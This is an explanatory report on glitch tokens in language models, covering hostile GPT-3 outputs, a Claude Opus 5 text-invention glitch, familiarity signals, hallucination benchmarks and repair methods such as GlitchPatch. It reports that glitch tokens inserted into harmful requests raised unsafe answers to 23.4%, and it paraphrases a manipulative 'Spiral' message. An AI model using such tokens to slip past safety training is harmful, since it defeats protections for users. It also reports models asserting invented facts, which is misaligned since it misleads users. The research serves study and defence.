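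Davinci-instruct-beta changed during 2023. At the start of the year, the model answered the token made of question marks and hyphens with that insult every time. By the end of the year, it did so in about 3% of runs and repeated the token correctly in the rest. The reply about the world of madness became an endless loop that began with the same words. Watkins found only small differences in the model's probabilities, which suggests a slight adjustment was enough to replace an insult with a correct answer.

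OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can run the missing controls on the models that produced the most famous outputs.

### How a model infers who is speaking

A base model learns from text by novelists, programmers, preachers and people arguing on forums. The next word often depends on who is writing, so the model predicts better if it picks up clues about the writer. "I'm afraid" continues one way in a letter from a doctor and another way in a ghost story. The model has to infer the kind of writer from the vocabulary, layout and other features of the preceding text, because it receives no separate input with that information.

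In a chat product, the layout indicates that an assistant speaks next, and instruction tuning makes a polite and helpful persona by far the most probable. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in the internal numbers of several models corresponding to this persona. Base models have this direction too, and in them it is associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, so the assistant may inherit some of its character from people like these in the training text.

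To test whether the direction controls the persona, Anthropic shifted the internal activations of instruction-tuned models along it in both directions. Shifting them towards the assistant end made the models less likely to follow prompts that asked them to play a role. The opposite shift made them more likely to take on other identities, and some began to make up human life stories for themselves.

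According to the persona explanation, a barely trained token removes or distorts some of the clues about who is speaking. Davinci-instruct-beta was an early model, and its assistant persona was probably less firmly established than those of later models. When it couldn't read a request, it may have continued the text as a website's error message, a public announcement or a scene from a story. "You're a jerk" would then be a character's line. This explanation fits the replies that contain "you say" or "the computer said". It also fits GPT-2 XL, which had no assistant persona and sometimes continued the text as a god or a dragon.

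This also helps explain why the prompt's wording mattered so much. A request for a folktale, an interview with a deity and a demand that ends in "immediately!" each suggest a different kind of speaker. If the token has a weak association of its own, such as a slight similarity to "antagonist", the model can combine it with the suggested speaker to produce a consistent villain.

This explanation can fit almost any output after the fact, because there is always some speaker who might have said it. It would be more convincing if it predicted the speaker in advance. Anthropic's experiments changed the internal numbers directly and didn't involve glitch tokens. A researcher could connect those experiments to glitch tokens by giving an open model the same request twice, once with a glitch token and once with a normal word, and measuring whether the glitch token moves the model's internal numbers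 further from the assistant end.

### Claude Opus 5 and the missing text

In a more recent case, a model confused its own words with the user's, even though the input contained no strange token. In July 2026, users reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave odd replies to a short message that referred to some text but didn't include it. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum thread, the model often invented the text instead of pointing out that it was missing. The invented text was sometimes a message in the style of a user and sometimes a long conversation between a user and an assistant. When people asked the model why it had written this, its replies attributed the text to them.

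The message contained only familiar words, so the cause can't be a lack of training on its tokens, as it is with glitch tokens. Participants in the thread suggested that the model was behaving like a base model and continuing the user's message as if it were unfinished, which would explain why it attributed the text to the user. But a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and it may have generated a plausible reason because it was asked for one.

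The comparison with a base model isn't perfect either. The thread's author noticed that the invented users wrote with Claude's favourite words and punctuation, although another participant found the style more human than usual. Some of the assistant's habits seem to have carried over into the characters it invented.

Some of the invented text was disturbing, including conversations about mental-health crises and a message telling Claude that its identity was a mask and that it should obey a hidden intelligence called the Spiral. In the reply, this message appears as something a user might send to manipulate Claude, though out of context it looks like a model revealing a secret self. One participant thought such material came from the model's safety training, which would include examples of manipulation for it to resist.

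The thread has the same selection problem as the GPT-3 reports. Its author says the linked examples are the most shocking, not typical. The participant who saw almost nothing but safety-related conversations had mostly used a version of the message that mentioned a transcript, which may have prompted the model to write conversations.

The behaviour also depended on the setup. One person got it about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the developer interface, and a third suspected that it didn't work on some accounts. Confusion about the speaker remains the most natural explanation, but it isn't established, because nobody in the thread ran a controlled comparison or measured the model's internal numbers.

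### What hostile output shows about a model's aims

A hostile sentence shows that a model can write such a sentence and that a particular input made it probable. Showing that the model aims to harm or dominate people would require evidence that it works towards that result in many situations, however the request is worded, and preferably in its actions as well as its text.

The " petertodd" outputs don't meet this standard. Models made the token a destroyer in some stories and a saviour in others, and one model described it as an anti-hero while another described it as a hero. When Watkins asked a neutral question, the answer was possibly a "neutron". One of the most reliable insults almost disappeared after a small, unexplained change in the model. The experiments also collected only text, and the models had no goal to pursue and no means of acting, so even a consistent villain would have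 been only a character in that text.

When a model writes "I am the most powerful", "I" doesn't necessarily refer to the model. GPT-2 XL's claim to have led its listeners out of Egypt is plainly a quotation, and the Spiral message from Claude Opus 5 was addressed to Claude. Before treating a statement as evidence about a model, a reader has to work out whose statement it is.

None of this shows that the models were harmless or that they had no aims. Insults don't prove that a model has a harmful tendency, and it could have one that no strange token brings out, even if its answers are polite. A model that can run programs or send messages might also act as the character it has taken on, which could cause damage even if the character is temporary and doesn't reflect a lasting goal. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to give a model with such tools the same task with and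 without the strange input and compare what it does.

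## When does a model recognise that it does not know a word?

A model can respond to a glitch token with an evasive reply such as "I can't hear you", which could be mistaken for an admission of ignorance, without having registered that anything is unfamiliar. A model may distinguish "brogmub" from a real word, have an internal signal that it lacks information about the string, or report this in its reply. It can do any of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

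### Telling words from pseudowords

Psychologists test people's vocabulary by showing them a real word next to an invented one and asking which is real. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, adapted this test for language models. They used the program Wuggy to make pseudowords from 1,000 common words and 1,000 rare ones, so that "sending" became "monding". Instead of asking the models a question, they put a space before each string and measured its average *surprisal*:

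surprisal = −(1/n) Σ_i ln P(t_i | everything before t_i)

Here t_1 to t_n are the string's tokens. A model passed an item if the real word had the lower surprisal. Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers trained small models on 10 million words of text, chosen to resemble the language children encounter. Some models received text as word pieces from byte-pair encoding (BPE) and others as single characters. The researchers then repeated the test inside sentences, first where the real word fit and then where it did not. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model of each kind.

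| Test | Common words, word pieces | Common words, characters | Rare words, word pieces | Rare words, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 83.6% | 99.0% | 68.6% | 93.3% |
| Fitting sentence | 92.7% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 94.7% |
| Unrelated sentence | 83.7% | 99.0% | 76.1% | 92.5% |

Even the smallest character model, with about half a million parameters, scored 97.6% on common words without context. A word-piece model from the Pythia family, with 1 billion parameters and far more training text, scored 87.5%. The Pythia model reached 97.7% when the words appeared in fitting sentences, but those sentences also make the real word easier to predict, so the higher score partly measures whether the model expected that word.

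The scoring may put word-piece models at a disadvantage. A common word is often a single token, and any particular word is improbable when only a space precedes it. A pseudoword usually has several pieces, and the later ones can be easy to predict from the earlier ones, which makes its tokens more probable on average. This could explain why a word-piece version of GPT-2 scored 35.6% on common words, worse than guessing, but 79.1% on rare ones. Word-piece models may still hold information about which words are real, since Kaplan and colleagues could usually tell real words from shuffled ones using Llama 2's internal vectors.

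Any list of non-words may also include real words. Bunzeck and Zarrieß give "moggie" as an example of a non-word, but it is an informal British word for a cat.

### Signals of familiarity inside a model

To report that a word is unfamiliar, a model needs to detect whether it has any information about the string, which is different from detecting whether the string is a word. Most research on this uses names, such as those of people or films, because researchers can check what information a model has about them.

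Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal vector down into a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called *features*, often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each feature, the researchers calculated

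separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in those titles is familiar, so the feature can't simply detect odd strings.

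To find out whether the features affect what a model writes, Ferrando and colleagues changed the vector **x** at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

**x** ← **x** + α**d**

Here **d** is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma 2 decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model refuse slightly less often and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

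The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own vectors in those layers, so these results show what the direction can do when a large amount of it is added. In the opposite experiment, the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write anything along the "unknown" direction. Refusals became much less common, which is a better sign that the model normally uses this direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

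The features came from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that later training linked refusals to an existing signal. They also found that strengthening the "unknown" feature made later layers attend less to the name, including in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it, which may explain why the signal exists in a base model.

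### How a half-familiar name leads to invention

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. The researchers compared its responses when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it didn't know. They found that any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features. The name "Michael Jordan" also activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so the model apologised instead of answering.

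When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". Contrary to the account's prediction, strengthening the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

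The same account explains how the model can make up an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the information asked for. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study and whose name it apparently didn't recognise.

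An invented word that resembles a real one might have the same effect. "Toutured" could activate enough of what the model has learned about "tortured" to suppress a refusal. Neither study tested pseudowords, and the response to "Michael Joordan" shows that a near match doesn't always count as known.

### Having the signal without using it

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and honesty in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study asked them one-sentence questions about 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories, including athletes and cities.

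A simple measure of how concentrated a model's internal activity was, taken before the model wrote anything, separated famous names from invented ones. In a random pair of one famous and one invented name, the famous name scored as more familiar 95% to 100% of the time. The measure separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so it seems to track how familiar a name is rather than whether the person or place exists.

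The replies reflected almost none of this. The models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Only two answers were refusals, one was hedged, and the rest were direct assertions.

Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. When all five sampled answers had to be correct, the smallest model succeeded for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. A more lenient standard raised these figures to 6 and 33. Small models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added a title the athlete had never won.

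In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested twelve models from four families. In the models with extra Polish training, the familiarity score rose with page views of a name's Polish Wikipedia article. In the others, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the score separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity. A model can therefore register degrees of familiarity, at least for subjects its training covered well.

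Only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, declined questions without any intervention. Pushing its internal vector towards "unfamiliar" in a single layer raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, while pushing it the other way lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. Together with the Bielik results, this suggests that models often have a usable signal of unfamiliarity but differ in whether they have been trained to act on it.

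Asking a model directly may not reveal the signal that it does not know a word. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know...?" and allowed only yes or no, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about.

### Explaining things that don't exist

In April 2025, Google's AI Overviews explained invented idioms instead of indicating that they were unfamiliar. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes how users typed a nonsense phrase followed by the word "meaning". A WIRED article, quoted in the linguist Arnold Zwicky's *Hallucinated proverbs* (2025), reports that the system interpreted "a loose dog won't surf" as a playful way of saying that something was unlikely. The system would also explain the origins of such sayings, and these explanations had to be false because the sayings had just been made up.

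People shared the funniest results, so these examples can't show how often the system failed. The word "meaning" also implies that the phrase has one. To measure how much that matters, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses a set of 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Octave of Florian". Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each item existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another model judged whether each reply held back from answering, and any reply that didn't counted as false.

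The table gives the share of false answers for some of the 23 models on smaller samples from the collection.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Name: does it exist? | Name: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
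| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted only 6% of the nonexistent terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when asked what they meant, so it must often have had the information it needed to object. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 33% of the terms, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 explained 51%, about twice as many as the much smaller Llama 3.1.

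Some of these "false" answers may be sensible. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so anyone who knows both words can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. A model that gives this definition has interpreted the phrase correctly, even if no doctor has ever used it. This problem affects the question about meaning more than the others, because you can't work out when a term was coined from its parts. For terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered the question about dates only 14% of the time.

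A reply that abstains can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstaining and found false or invented claims about related subjects in 11 of them. Mistral's reply about the "Delta Air train crash", for example, stated that this wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that the researchers marked as invented.

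Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots refrain from explaining invented terms, probably because a search for such a term finds nothing. AI Overviews, which appears above search results, still explained the badger idiom, so access to a search engine isn't enough. The system also has to treat the lack of results as evidence that the phrase is invented.

### Recognition or a habit of refusing?

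A model that declines every question would never explain an invented word, so a low rate of made-up explanations is little evidence that a model recognises unknown words unless it also answers questions about real things. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, which did well in Jung and Gonen's test, also tended to decline more often when asked about common, real concepts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that generates new questions about non-existent things, such as a made-up bookstore in Hong Kong, each time it runs. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) applied this test to two small models. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39% of the invented things as real, and Ling-mini-2.0 accepted 80%. But 564 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals contained the same opening, "As of now, there is no...". The study does not establish whether LLaDA2.0-mini is better at recognising unfamiliar names or has learned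 a stock reply that it uses too readily.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) provides a clearer comparison because it tested models on impossible coding requests and included ordinary ones as a control. The 17 models made something up in 54% of their responses to the 270 impossible requests, refused in 31%, and found another legitimate answer in 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Only one of their 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. These models could have refused impossible requests much more often without being overcautious.

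The wording of a yes-or-no question can also make a model appear to know whether a phrase is real. *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented Persian idioms, asking whether each was real and, separately, whether it was fake. One invented idiom changed a real saying about the moon not staying behind the clouds into a saying about the sun. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the idioms as real under one wording and 3.5% under the other. GPT-4.1 was more consistent, at 21.5% and 7.5%.

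The paper's main text links the higher rates to "Is it fake?", but its appendix reverses the labels on the two questions, so it isn't clear which wording caused more errors. A preference for answering "yes" or "no" could produce a gap either way. This part of the test contained no real idioms, so it can't show whether even the steadier models could tell real idioms from fake ones.

Models differ widely in how readily they challenge a question. BullshitBench v2, a benchmark described by Arena in 2026, contains 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48% and GPT-4o-mini to 2%. Letting models reason for longer often made them object less, possibly because they had learned to solve whatever problem they received. An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the score reflects a model's style of reply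 as well as its ability to detect nonsense, because the benchmark heavily rewards a flat refusal to engage and gives less credit to a model that notices the problem but still tries to help.

### When a guess is the right answer

Whether a model should guess depends on what the user wants and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so guessing pays when

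p > c / (1 + c)

If a model loses no points for mistakes, it should always guess. If it loses 3 points for a mistake, it should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Jung and Gonen cite research that links made-up answers to training that doesn't penalise mistakes, which encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain.

Some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong guess about what "a loose dog won't surf" means is unlikely to hurt anyone. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that didn't exist. They graded invented content by what it could lead a clinician to do, because a made-up treatment protocol is more dangerous than a made-up citation.

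Labelling a guess makes it less harmful if it is wrong, because the reader knows to check it. Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstaining if it openly breaks an unknown term into parts and guesses from those. For example, a model could reply that it doesn't know "levamisole dermatitis" as an established term, but that the words suggest a skin inflammation caused by levamisole, which is more useful than a bare refusal.

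The wording of a question can change the task. An invented meaning is a wrong answer to "What does this saying mean?", which is about established usage, but a plausible interpretation is a good answer to "What might this saying mean?", even if nobody has ever used the saying. Guessing was the correct response in de Varda and colleagues' study because they had asked people for plausible meanings. Jung and Gonen report no separate results for the "might" wording. A useful experiment would give a model the same invented phrases in both wordings and check whether it presents its answer as fact only when it has grounds to. A model has better grounds for an interpretation when the phrase appears in a passage that makes its meaning clear.

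A model should also be careful about claiming that a word doesn't exist. When Jung and Gonen ran a web search on some of their invented terms, it flagged 4.6% as real. New slang and regional words like "moggie" may also be missing from a model's training text. In all these cases, a model can be right that it doesn't know a word but wrong that the word doesn't exist.

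## How common are glitch tokens now, and can they be repaired?

The GPT-3 models with the best-known glitch tokens are gone, but newer models have glitch tokens too. Estimates of their share of a model's vocabulary range from about 0.1% to almost 20%. Much of that variation arises because researchers define failure differently.

### Screening the embeddings

Testing every token in a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Land and Bartolo first look for embeddings that appear undertrained. If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, they look for embeddings that weight decay has shrunk.

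If one table serves both purposes, they compare directions instead. They start with tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as entries that developers reserved for later, and average their output vectors to get a reference vector **r**. For each token i, with output vector **u**_i, they then calculate

distance = 1 − cos(**u**_i, **r**)

Absent tokens share a direction, so tokens close to that direction are suspicious. The researchers then run their repetition prompts on the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary.

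These counts leave out tokens that contain only part of a character, and *unreachable* tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text. Command R, a model from Cohere, had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. They were untrained, but nobody could trigger them by typing.

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they confirmed 556 of 128,256 tokens, or 0.43%. These counts can be too low because they checked only the most suspect 2% of each vocabulary. In a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens they checked were confirmed as under-trained, so many more probably lay just outside that 2%.

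### Searching for uncertainty

A token's embedding can look normal even if the model handles the token badly. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore search for tokens that leave a model uncertain about what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the start of the answer, and calculate the *entropy* of the next token's probabilities:

H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A model that can copy a token should be nearly certain of the answer, so high entropy suggests a glitch token.

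The program doesn't have to measure the entropy of every token. It starts from one token, with embedding **e**, and finds the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings. It then estimates the entropy for each neighbour **e′**:

H(**e′**) ≈ H(**e**) + **g** · (**e′** − **e**)

The gradient **g** describes how the entropy changes as the embedding changes, so the program uses it to estimate the entropy of neighbouring tokens. Because **g** is the slope at a single point, the estimates work only over short distances. The program tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, then continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with each of the three prompts.

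Wu and colleagues let each method test 2,000 tokens in each of ten models. Their search found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's screen. The biggest improvement was in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where their search found 532 instead of 186. In Qwen2.5, the older screen found slightly more, 1,893 compared with 1,839.

A search for tokens that produce high-entropy output could miss a token that a model always misreads in the same way. For example, text-davinci-003 was almost certain to replace " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", so the entropy of its output was close to zero.

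### Testing the whole vocabulary

In *GlitchPatch*, published in October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They also reported results for repetition and spelling only, and for repetition alone. For five of the models, the table gives the share of the vocabulary that failed.

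| Model | Repetition | Repetition or spelling | Any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is about 40 times Land and Bartolo's figure for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. One reason for the gap is that models often miscount or misspell ordinary words. Across the ten models, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting task.

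Tang and colleagues argue that these failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passed the counting task. But a general weakness at counting could produce the same result, since some ordinary tokens, such as longer ones, are harder to count than others.

Without counting and spelling, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B is still 9.1%, so the repetition tests must differ too. Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to copy it exactly in reply to one prompt, while Land and Bartolo counted it only if its probability stayed below 1%. A model that gives the right token a probability of 20% and a wrong one 60% fails the first test but not the second. Tang and colleagues also included tokens that contain only part of a character.

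The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the larger one failed on about 6,000 fewer tokens, so some failures depend on the model's capability and not just its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's range of 0.1% to 1% is a better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, while the GlitchPatch figures measure how many cause errors in at least one simple task.

Many of the tokens also caused trouble in more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about named things, sentences to copy and code to complete. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Running the same tasks with normal tokens would show how many of these failures the glitch tokens caused.

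Glitch tokens seem to matter less when an answer doesn't depend on them. They appeared in only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

A hobbyist's survey from January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, looked for glitch tokens in V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The hobbyist removed most Chinese text and broken characters from the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, then used two slightly different prompts to ask V3 to repeat each of the remaining 70,698.

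In many of the failures, the model completed a word fragment, as GPT-3 did with "earance". For example, V3 turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. Other tokens had less predictable effects. V3 read " Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or the letters "MR", and when asked about "John Nameeee", it wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist.

R1 sometimes treated the token " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning, which cut the reasoning short and made its output confused. So a misread token can disrupt the structure of a conversation as well as its meaning.

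V3 had evidently received a little training on some tokens. It replaced *kasarangang*, the Cebuano word for "moderate", with "temperature" or "°C". The survey's author suggests that Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe temperatures. V3 seemed to have learned less about tokens such as "referentziak", which it replaced with a word that suited the context, a copy of the previous word or nothing.

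The survey gives no total. A reader also pointed out that the quotation marks in its prompts changed how the tokenizer split certain strings, so the model never received some of the tokens the survey meant to test.

### Closed models

Researchers can't inspect the embeddings of a closed model, but they can test it on suspicious strings found in an open model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings, such as "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". GPT-4o had a new tokenizer and new problem tokens, including phrases from Chinese advertisements.

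To find candidate glitch tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo searched a published tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, notes another tokenizer change in Claude Opus 4.7, so older lists of glitch tokens may not work on later Claude models.

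OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. The model's embeddings offer clues to which tokens might cause problems in closed models. Many odd strings in GPT-OSS have unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would miss them. GPT-5, which shares GPT-OSS's vocabulary, was asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similar meaning suggests that the token had received some training.

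Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the evidence they cite is weak. For GPT-6, they cite a bug report about endless repetition, but DeepSeek's models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly even when the conversation contains no glitch token. The Claude Opus 5 reports concern a message made up of familiar words. No one has published a count of glitch tokens for either model.

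### Repairing "fortawesome"

Tang and colleagues illustrate repair with "fortawesome", a single glitch token. When they asked a model about it, the model described a game about building forts, apparently recognizing "fort" but not what the name refers to. When they asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described a library of icons.

A user could fix this by adding the space, but that changes the text, which may not be acceptable in a file name or a line of code. The alternative is to change the tokens without changing the text.

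The simplest way is to delete the tokenizer's last merge rule for "fortawesome", so that the model receives two smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this with all the glitch tokens in two models:

| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch tokens in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 9.7% | Rose from 17.2% to 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.7% | 6.5% | Rose from 11.9% to 12.7% |

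The total rose because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens. In Llama, deleting the rules fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

The damage occurs because the tokenizer builds some longer, normal tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8, for example, it needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on a word it previously handled well.

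GlitchPatch doesn't change the merge rules, so the tokenizer splits text as usual and "Infrastructure" stays a single token. Before the model receives the tokens, a second program replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. For example, it could replace "fortawesome" with *fort* and *awesome*.

### Choosing the replacement

The text of most glitch tokens can be split into smaller tokens in several ways. Undoing the last merge for each glitch token, without affecting other words, fixed only 38% to 44% of them in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%. The models evidently handle some familiar pieces better than others, even when the pieces spell the same string.

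GlitchPatch therefore searches for a good sequence for each token. It ranks the possible sequences by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail simple tests. It then tries up to eight of them in 12 prompts about repetition, spelling and length, and gives each a score:

score = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of failed prompts that the new sequence fixes, P is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, and R is the number of those that it now fails. A is the number of extra tokens.

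Suppose a model passes four of the 12 prompts with "fortawesome", and a two-token replacement fixes seven more and breaks none. The score is 7/12 − 0.0025, or about 0.58. If the replacement also breaks one prompt, the score drops to 0.08. That is still above the minimum of 0.05, so the program could accept the replacement, but would rank it below almost any alternative that breaks nothing.

A sequence must also pass three tests, and the best one must then pass four more, or the program keeps the original token. It also does so if the model failed all 12 prompts, because the formula would then divide by zero. This affected about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8. Another 5% had no usable alternative spelling in the vocabulary.

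Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens, or 84.0% excluding the counting task. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal tokens broke, because the program replaces only tokens on its list.

These figures come from the same three kinds of task that guided the search, though with different wording. Accuracy improved less on the more realistic tasks, rising from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about named things, from 39.5% to 65.7% on copying sentences, and from 52.6% to 68.3% on completing code.

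The repair also helps locate the fault, because it changes only the model's input. It fixed 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition task, so the model could write those strings once it received them in a readable form. This doesn't show that the model can produce the original single tokens, because it can now copy each string piece by piece.

### Repairs inside the model

Other methods change the model itself. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. This gives the token a more ordinary vector, but its new neighbours may have little to do with its meaning. In a model that uses one embedding table for both input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token.

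*GlitchProber* (2024) learns the usual activity of certain neurons from normal tokens, then corrects that activity while the model runs if a glitch token produces something different. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds trained weights totaling less than 0.1% of the model's size, with a gate that switches them on only for certain inputs.

Tang and colleagues compared these methods with GlitchPatch on the same ten models. The table gives averages, except for the third column, which totals the damage across about 1.58 million normal tokens.

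| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber (activations) | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | About 9% |
| GlitchEdit (embeddings) | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner (added weights) | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch (token sequence) | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

The internal repairs broke very few normal tokens, so GlitchPatch's main advantages are that it repairs more glitch tokens and uses fewer resources. But GlitchPatch's developers ran that comparison, and Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner in their own tests. Different models and definitions could explain the gap, and an independent test would be more convincing than either result.

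Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. Tang and colleagues added them to 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%, and GlitchEdit, the next best method, reduced it to 8.8%. Without results for the same requests with the glitch tokens removed, it isn't clear how much of the 23.4% the tokens caused.

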